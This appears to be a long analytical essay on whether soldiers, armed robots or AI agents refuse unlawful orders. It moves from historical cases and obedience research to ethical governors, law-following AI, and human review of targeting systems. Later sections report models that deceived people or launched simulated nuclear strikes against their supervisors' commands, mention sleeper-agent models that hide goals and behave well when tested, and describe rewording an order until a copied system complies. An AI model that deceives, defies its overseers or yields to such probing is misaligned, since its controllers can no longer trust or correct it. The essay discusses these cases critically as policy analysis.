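On 16 March 1968 American infantry killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting them, saw soldiers closing in on villagers sheltering in a bunker. He landed between them, told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and called in other helicopters, which flew about ten villagers out. He then reported the killing, and his superiors ordered the company to stop. Inside the company, a few riflemen refused Lieutenant William Calley's orders to shoot, but others did the shooting instead. Thompson was able to save people because he had an armed helicopter and superiors of his own to report to.

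Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computers indicated one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. A surprise attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, ground radar showed nothing, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had passed it on as genuine. His case supports having a sceptical person check information as it enters the chain of command, which is a different job from carrying out orders.

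### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. Outsiders had long known the outline of the story, but the details emerged only when a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) notes that the video indicates the trial took place on 17 March 1990.

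Xu Qinxian was in hospital with kidney stones when headquarters summoned him. His superiors told him to send 15,000 troops with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. When he asked what "other weapons" in the order meant, they said heavy machine guns. According to Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he told the court he had then objected that the protests were a mass political movement and called for a political solution. He had said that if the government had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He had also suggested that the leadership, and possibly the National People's Congress, discuss the matter first. He said that the lines were clear in battle, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and whoever carried out the task might become a sinner of history.

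Xu refused only to command the operation himself. His superiors insisted that he pass the order on, and he telephoned it to Wang Fuyi, his army's political commissar. Wang testified that Xu said he could not command the operation and left the others to decide who would. Xu's lawyer argued that this was "passive non-execution" and that Xu had not obstructed the troops. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

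The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without Xu. Crowds blocked the first troops to arrive, and the leadership pulled them back and summoned more units from across the country. On 3 and 4 June soldiers, including some from the 38th, fired on protesters and bystanders. They killed hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

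Xu's refusal shows that one officer can do little if his superiors have time to find another, even when he commands one of the country's best armies. Xu's superiors had more than two weeks. The plotters in Moscow had to take the parliament within a night or two, so they did not have time to look for officers to replace any who refused.

### How many refuse

These cases are famous because somebody refused, so we can't tell from them how common refusal is. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops. About 80% understood that they had a duty to disobey certain orders, and only 9% said they would "obey any order", according to UMass Amherst (2025). They were much more willing to obey when asked about particular orders. When the first question was about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey,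 compared with 56% of troops who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. In Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty*, the researchers write that between a third and a half would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb the city, depending on the scenario. Whether they would actually refuse is "a murkier question", according to the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

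Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a massacre in which most of the men assigned to shoot did so, although they had a real choice. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 German policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them that they were to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. Browning worked from West German prosecutors' interrogations of 210 of the men in the 1960s. He estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it, either by asking or by slipping away, and that at least 80% kept shooting.

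The men who refused suffered no serious punishment. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), agreed that the men could have declined, though he blamed German antisemitism where Browning stressed conformity and the wish not to leave the killing to one's comrades. This history weakens the refusal argument, because the order at Józefów was as manifestly wrong as an order can be and refusing carried little risk, yet the refusals saved nobody. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

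People have committed history's atrocities, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin uses soldiers' misconduct to argue for robots. This need not defeat the refusal argument, which only compares soldiers with machines that always obey. The massacre at Józefów even fits a weak form of the argument's second premise, that soldiers refuse more often when the order is terrible. Soldiers obey almost all routine orders, so the evasion rate of 10% to 20% there suggests that a terrible order does make refusal more likely. But stopping a massacre takes a far higher rate when men act side by side and any of them can do another's share.

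Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale also found that many people obey orders to hurt someone. In his *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), a man in a laboratory coat told 40 volunteers to give a learner in another room increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the volunteers, or 65%, continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (2014), by Alexander Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry, pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. In a 2020 article based on Milgram's archive, Perry and other colleagues found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so Milgram's 65% probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Jerry Burger repeated the study in 2009 but halted it at 150 volts for ethical reasons,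 and 70% of his participants were ready to go on.

Those who are more hopeful that soldiers will refuse wrongful orders usually cite the historian S.L.A. Marshall, but his evidence is doubtful. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that no more than about 15% to 25% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a given action, and readers have taken this as proof of a deep reluctance to kill. Marshall said he had interviewed men from some 400 companies just after they had fought. When Roger Spiller looked for the evidence in the 1980s, he found no statistics in Marshall's notes, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war, and found complaints about too much firing and hardly any about too little. Even if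 Marshall had been right, his numbers would be weak evidence for refusal, because soldiers who failed to shoot at armed Germans were not disobeying wrongful orders.

### When armies change sides

One soldier's refusal seldom stops anything, but large-scale defection can bring down a ruler. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They counted a defection when security forces failed on a large scale to carry out orders, and estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed when this happened as when it did not.

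That figure must refer to odds, because many campaigns also succeeded without defections. An estimate so large is also bound to be imprecise, and it mixes cause with effect, since defections help bring rulers down but soldiers also desert rulers who seem finished. The result still makes it hard to argue that defection is irrelevant. More recent campaigns have done worse. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, partly because governments had learned how to deal with them.

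In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), Zoltan Barany examines why some armies defect, using cases from Iran in 1979 to the Arab uprisings of 2011. He gives most weight to the army itself: whether its officers and units are united, how well the regime has treated them, and whether the generals think the regime is legitimate. Conscripts are also less willing than professionals to fire on crowds, since they have only recently left civilian life and will soon return to it.

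Eva Bellin's *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) compares the Arab cases. Tunisia's army had its own promotion rules and few ties to President Ben Ali's family, so its officers could expect to keep their careers without him. The army did not save him, although it is disputed whether he ever ordered it to fire. In Syria and Bahrain, the forces fired on protesters. The rulers there had filled the key posts with relatives or members of their own religious minority, who had a great deal to lose if the regime fell.

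Rulers can therefore select soldiers who will not refuse. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy governs a mostly Shia population and has recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan and elsewhere into its security forces. In 2011 it also called in troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This weakens the refusal argument, because soldiers selected for loyalty may restrain a ruler hardly more than machines would. But a ruler who relies on such soldiers needs a loyal group large enough to guard the rest of the country and must keep paying it, and an army chosen for loyalty tends to fight badly against foreign enemies. He would not face these limits if he could buy obedient machines.

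### Refusing the wrong orders

Soldiers also refuse orders that they ought to obey. In March 1920 right-wing troops marched on Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. The defence minister wanted the army to resist, but General Hans von Seeckt and most of the other senior officers refused to let soldiers fire on their former comrades. The government fled, and a general strike ended the coup after four days. The officers had refused a lawful order because of who the rebels were, and a few weeks later the army readily put down an armed workers' rising in the Ruhr.

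Some refusals have nothing to do with the use of force. More than 8,000 American service members were discharged for refusing an order to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Many of them acted on conscience, as the major in the German software case did, and an army that leaves room for refusals like the major's will have to tolerate some like theirs.

Officers who are independent enough to refuse a president may also decide to remove him. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Coups are a reason to doubt that human soldiers protect democracy, and in some countries a more obedient army would be an improvement. But plotters also need other soldiers to obey them, and coups often fail because those soldiers refuse.

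### What makes refusal likely

Milgram varied his experiment in ways that help explain the historical record. When the learner was out of sight, 65% of participants went to the highest switch, but this fell to 40% when he sat in the same room and 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. In another version, the participant only read out the test while someone else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. People who contribute to harm without seeing it or directly causing it are the least likely to stop. After Józefów, Reserve Police Battalion 101's commanders acted on a similar insight by leaving much of the shooting to auxiliaries from Eastern Europe. The policemen found it easier to load people onto trains than to shoot them.

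The pilots in Israel's dispute over the May 2023 airstrike were far from the people they killed, and lawyers had cleared the target. Moving soldiers away from their victims can therefore weaken the restraint long before machines replace them. An army with a human operator for every drone would still lose some refusals that infantry on the spot might have made.

Physical closeness to the victims has limited effect if a soldier does not see them as his own people. The men at Józefów stood next to the people they shot, whereas many of the militiamen in Leipzig came from local factories and could expect to meet colleagues or relatives in the crowd. In 2023 many Israeli reservists, including pilots, told their superiors that they would stop reporting for duty if the government continued with its plan to weaken the courts. Critics cited by Just Security asked why the same pilots did not refuse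 on behalf of Palestinians. Overall, a ruler's own citizens have more reason to count on soldiers' refusals than foreigners or a despised minority do, so the record supports the argument about coups better than the argument about atrocities abroad.

A soldier also has to consider who will be in power next year. By October 1989 Honecker was 77 and ill, and Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue him. The Moscow plotters looked nervous at their own press conference. East German and Soviet officers could reasonably fear that a later government would put them on trial for obeying. In Beijing, Deng Xiaoping had the party elders behind him and was removing the leaders who disagreed, so obeying was safer. So soldiers' refusals are least dependable against a ruler who is firmly in control.

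Finally, soldiers are much more willing to refuse once they see others do it. In a version of Milgram's experiment where two actors sat beside the participant and refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to the highest switch. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied real cases and found, according to Talking Points Memo, that when some troops disobey, others find the courage more easily, and that open refusal has more effect than evasion. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that each officer in a coup tries to join the side he expects the others to join, so plotters need to make their victory look certain. The Moscow plotters failed at this on the evening of 19 August, when state television showed Yeltsin on a tank, calling for resistance.

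The Chinese authorities took more care. At Xu's trial, the prosecutors read out foreign news reports of his refusal and leaflets from the square that called him a hero, and accused him of emboldening the protesters and making the troops' task harder. The prosecutors had reason to exaggerate the damage, but the authorities tried him in secret, evidently because they thought news of one general's refusal could spread to others.

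## Whether a machine could be built to refuse

The refusal argument assumes that machines would obey whoever controls them. Soldiers refuse terrible orders only some of the time, so a machine could match them without being very good at refusing. Older designs check each attack against a list of rules, while newer proposals rely on AI models that can read the law.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech made the best-known case for armed robots that refuse in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, based on the book, claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. Arkin (2013) adds that he does not advocate robot weapons and that public discussion might lead to a ban.

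A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in a doorway is armed may shoot, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait because it has no life to protect, and it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster. They need not share the human habit of fitting new facts to a first impression, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

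Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by the U.S. Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops favoured treating all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

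An official in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment, and the real figure may be higher because people tend to under-report their own misconduct.

The survey supports Arkin on crimes that soldiers commit without orders, but the refusal argument is mainly about crimes that leaders order. Arkin's list of reasons why civilians die in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also forcing a population to comply and killing to help win the war. He considers all these motives alien to AI, but a robot can carry out a leader's order without sharing his reasons. The policemen at Józefów started shooting because Major Trapp had told them to, not because they were angry. Robots without anger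 would prevent such a massacre only if they could also refuse orders.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a component for this purpose and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, and works in six steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack, such as dropping a bomb on a group of fighters.
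2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements that are true or false. Examples are "the target is inside the permitted area" and "the target is near a cultural landmark". To count as identified, a target must pass a level of certainty fixed before the mission.
3. The governor compares these statements with its prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for that mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
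4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a rule in the mission's orders that requires an attack on this kind of target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It compares that harm with a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.
6. If the harm is within the limit, the robot may fire. If not, the governor blocks the attack and tells the operator why.

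The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation does, and the expected harm is within the limit.

The laboratory tested the governor in simulations. One copied a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the fighters were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but would probably kill whoever was in the taxi. Its rules allowed a small amount of civilian harm for a target of that importance.

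In these simulations, the designers assumed that the robot could already tell fighters from civilians, which is the hardest part of the work. Arkin himself lists this among the "daunting problems" that remain. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. That rule is easy to program, but the robot still has to recognise a surrender. A man wading across a stream with his rifle above his head may be surrendering or keeping it dry. Human Rights Watch objected in *Losing Humanity* that robots could not read human intentions well enough to make such distinctions.

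The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The governor applies this rule with a table that sets five levels of military importance against four levels of civilian harm, using values that the designers called purely hypothetical. Someone must still make the proportionality judgement by deciding, for example, that a convoy belongs at level 2 rather than level 4, or that the death of a taxi driver counts as "low" harm. Soldiers also find such judgements hard, and a careful table might do better than a frightened lieutenant. But a machine that takes its values from a commander cannot refuse when the commander sets them wrongly.

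Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, answer "an unequivocal yes" when they ask whether a robot should refuse an unethical order. But they also describe a way for people to override the governor. The final permission to fire is G ⊕ V, where G is 1 if the governor permits fire, V is 1 if people use the override, and each is otherwise 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, so using the override reverses whatever the governor decided.

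One operator can stop the robot from firing, but making it fire against its rules takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors think it may be wiser to omit the override that permits firing, so that the system can only err by not firing. With that override, the robot could stop a rogue sergeant acting alone, but not two officers following a rogue government's orders.

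### AI that follows the law

The governor's designers had to translate every rule into logic. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is no longer necessary, because language models can already interpret statutes and court decisions with some reliability. It proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. It defines an agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, so the proposal applies more to planners and officials than to infantry.

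Before acting, such an agent would find the relevant laws, consider whether the action would break them, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. It would refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. If a minister told it to find out who had leaked a document, it could examine the office's records but would not hack a journalist's phone. O'Keefe and his co-authors call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. In a critical study, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers this their central innovation.

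They think the need for such agents is greatest in government, because the usual deterrents are weakest there. Immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and an AI agent does not fear prison and has no reputation to lose. They chose law over morality as the standard because legislatures enact laws and courts settle disputes about them, whereas no list of moral principles has comparable authority.

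Models have become much better at legal work. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. But exam questions include the relevant facts, and an agent given only a set of coordinates may be unable to tell that they belong to a school.

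The larger weakness is that a terrible order can be legal. A Chinese court sent General Xu Qinxian to prison for refusing to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989. A machine that followed Chinese law as Chinese courts apply it would probably have obeyed the order. Law-following agents would restrain a leader who breaks the law much more than one who can rewrite it.

Forethought also recommends a narrower rule. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their systems from assisting coups, both in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. They also want systems that do AI research to refuse to weaken security or give other systems secret loyalties. A rule against coups requires less legal knowledge than obeying the whole law, since a robot could recognise that it is surrounding a parliament without understanding tax or shipping law. The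 rule might also still apply if the law changed. But it would not prevent an atrocity abroad, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as a coup.

### Who can change the rules

Whoever can edit a machine's rules can change what it refuses to do. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan place great responsibility on the people who write a robot's rules of engagement and those who turn them into code. These people usually work for the leaders the rules should restrain.

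Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, blamed senior civilian leaders for the confusion about prisoners that the 2006 survey found. It said they had discarded the rules and told commanders to "take the gloves off". Soldiers could ignore that message or complain about it to a newspaper, whereas a software update would loosen the rules for every robot at once.

The engineers told to install the update could refuse, as soldiers once could, but there would be far fewer of them, and a leader could replace them more easily. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against an AI company's own senior executives, and audits of each model, its training data and its training code. Arkin's laboratory required two people to approve any change to the robot's permanent rules.

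Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a check outside the agent. Every agent would be listed in an independent register, linked to a person or organisation accountable for it, and software would compare each of its actions with the law in force at that moment. A leader who wanted to remove the limits would then have to win over several institutions instead of one team of engineers. However, a leader who controls the legislature could change the law that the software enforces without removing the check.

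### A thousand copies

Robots that run the same software are likely to all refuse or all obey. The ruler in the earlier example has a force of 1,000, and his order fails if more than 300 refuse. That force could be made up of soldiers who each decide separately or machines that all decide alike.

| Probability of refusing | Chance that 1,000 soldiers stop the order | Chance that 1,000 identical machines stop it |
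|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 10% |
| 30% | About 49% | 30% |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 40% |

Identical machines are therefore sometimes the stronger restraint. When refusal is unlikely, too few soldiers drop out to matter, whereas there is at least a 10% chance that all the machines stop. When refusal is fairly likely, the soldiers almost certainly stop the order, but the machines probably do not. The difference would be smaller in real forces, because soldiers influence one another and machines on different streets will see different things even if they run the same software.

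A plotter with a copy of the robots' software can also test an order in private, rewording it until the copy complies. He cannot ask soldiers beforehand whether they would storm parliament, because somebody would report him. If each wording independently has a 90% chance of being refused, 20 attempts give him an 88% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.9²⁰). He can then send that wording to every robot in the force.

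An enemy could exploit the same uniformity. If he learns that the robots hold their fire near a hospital emblem, he can paint it on his trucks, and none of the robots will shoot at them. Soldiers might be fooled too, but some would soon notice that the emblem was on moving trucks and not on a building.

Buying systems from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, would make it less likely that every machine fails in the same way. How much it would help depends on how different the systems are. Models from different companies may share the same blind spots if they were trained on much the same text.

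### When the law is in dispute

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency and the assembly to end it. Within three hours, legislators had got into the building and voted to end it, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. A law-following machine outside the assembly at midnight would have had to decide whether to obey without that ruling. It might have been told by a constitutional lawyer that the president could not forbid the assembly to meet, and by one of the president's lawyers to clear the building.

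Participants at the 2025 workshop asked whether a machine should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. One proposal is for the machine to predict what a court would decide. This is sensible where judges are independent and have dealt with similar cases, but it fails against a ruler who has packed the court, because the machine would correctly predict that the judges would approve the ruler's orders.

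The machine also needs a rule for when it is unclear whether an order is lawful. If it refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, a careful plotter will give orders whose legality is open to doubt. If it refuses whenever there is serious doubt, any faction able to make a good legal argument might be able to immobilise the army, perhaps while the other side is staging a coup. Armies have never solved this problem for soldiers either, but soldiers can watch what others do and change their minds overnight, as units in Moscow did during the 1991 coup attempt, while a machine follows a rule that someone chose beforehand.

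### How to know what a system will do

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, consider it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no test comparable to the one inspectors used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Researchers are trying to read AI models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

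If a system refuses correctly in all of 3,000 independent test cases, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of the same kind. But a coup may not resemble any of the tests, and a system may behave well because it detects that someone is testing it. Forethought mentions experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

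War games give some idea of how language models behave when they control military force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose severe violence, including nuclear attacks.

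In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. None of the models ever gave in to its opponent or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing it only without a deadline would have given the wrong idea of how it behaves.

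The models in both experiments were playing a text game in which nobody could die, and they may have treated it as fiction. Payne's 21 games are also a small sample. Neither experiment tested refusal in the usual sense, because the models were playing leaders and had no unlawful order to refuse. Still, the results suggest that language models do not reliably share people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. That reluctance has limits too, since many American troops told pollsters that they would obey an order to bomb a city.

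A study by Xu and colleagues (2025) bears more directly on obedience. They tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, in simulated settings. Fujimoto and Benz report that some of the models deceived people without being told to, and that some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. In 2026, AI developers also reported that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do.

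So machines will not necessarily obey. But the disobedience in Xu's simulations did not restrain anyone. The refusal argument values soldiers who disobey mainly when an order is wrong, whereas these models disobeyed an order not to attack. A leader might also be able to train such faults out of his machines while keeping them obedient.

### Between obedience and judgement

A machine that never refuses will obey anyone who controls it, including someone who has stolen it, but one that refuses on its own judgement may be wrong and may be hard to overrule. Reducing one danger can increase the other, because whatever stops a bad leader from overriding the machine may also stop a good one from correcting it.

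Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, imagine a future system that continually reassesses whether an attack is proportionate and looks for signs that an order comes from revenge or self-preservation. It would reject even a lawful order if it attributed the order to human error. They compare it to an anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot who raises an aircraft's nose too far. The comparison also suggests that the machine could wrongly override a person. Regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes in which a faulty system had pushed the nose down.

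Armies ask less than this of a soldier, who has to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. Even then he is only supposed to decline to act, not to take command, and he must be ready to explain himself to a court. Armies can accept his use of judgement partly because he is only one soldier, and the rest of the company can carry on if he is wrong.

Engineers could aim for the same standard in a machine. It would presume that orders were lawful, refuse the plainly criminal ones, report its reasons and let people take it out of service. *Claude's Constitution* sets a similar standard for Anthropic's models, which may refuse to help but should not resist correction or shutdown. A mistaken refusal would then usually cause only a delay. In air defence, however, a ship that holds its fire for even a minute may be sunk.

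A machine like this could match a soldier who obeys most orders but refuses to carry out a massacre. The soldier may refuse because he has a cousin in the crowd or fears a later trial, while the machine refuses only because its designers made it do so. Every machine in the force may also refuse the same order. If the machines let people shut them down, a determined leader can replace them with a more obedient system, but that takes time. A plotter who has only one night may not be able to retrain and test his robots.

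## When human approval is a real check

Armies promise that a person will approve what an AI recommends, and they rarely propose to rely on the AI's own refusals. Admiral Cooper made this promise during the Iran campaign. But human approval doesn't restrain anyone if the person approves everything.

A captain who reviews airstrikes recommended by software needs information that does not come from the software, time to look at it, and the competence to judge it. She also needs the authority to say no, protection when she does, and enough responsibility for the result to make her careful. If she lacks any of these, her approval can become a formality, even though there is still nominally a human in the loop.

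### One minute in a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American air defence crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The crew were operating Patriot, a missile system that tracks and classifies whatever flies towards it. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no signal identifying it as friendly.

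A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Other units might have helped them identify the aircraft, but the crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

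On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew readied their launchers without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and units habitually left the system on its automated settings.

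The crew in Kuwait were free to hold their fire, but they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. They also had reason to think a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing. Air defence will often be too fast for a careful human check, but the army could still have supplied the missing equipment and given the crew practice with false alarms before the war.

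### What people do with a machine's advice

The crew's trust in Patriot looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or against one's own evidence. Horowitz and Kahn studied how readily people take a machine's advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then got advice from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

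Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% of those with a moderate background and 16% of those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Some of these switches corrected a mistake, so the figures measure willingness to follow advice more than automation bias. Still, they suggest that reviewers are easiest to sway when they know a little about AI and are unsure how to do the job without it.

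Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could see the right answer unaided. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a civilian. Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

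Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But West Point selects its students, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Cadets are also not yet officers, and none had worked a night shift approving targets.

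The experiments were easier for participants than a real operation would be. Everyone had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, which gave them a position to defend, whereas a reviewer in a targeting cell usually sees the machine's recommendation first. The experiments also did not test whether people notice what a machine's advice has left out, such as a clinic next door to the target.

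People can also be too suspicious of machines. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although, judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases where the advice merely confirmed the participant's answer. Their real-world example is the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

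Human review may become less effective as a system becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, so 5 in every 100 recommendations are errors that get through. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1%, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only a tenth of them. Fewer than one error per 100 recommendations now gets through, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing to the improvement. If an enemy then finds a way to fool the system and its error rate returns to 10%, 9 errors per 100 recommendations will get through until the reviewer becomes suspicious again.

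### Twenty seconds a target

The best-known account of approval as a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had helped generate targets with AI during the war in Gaza. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen someone. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was a man. He and his colleagues knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

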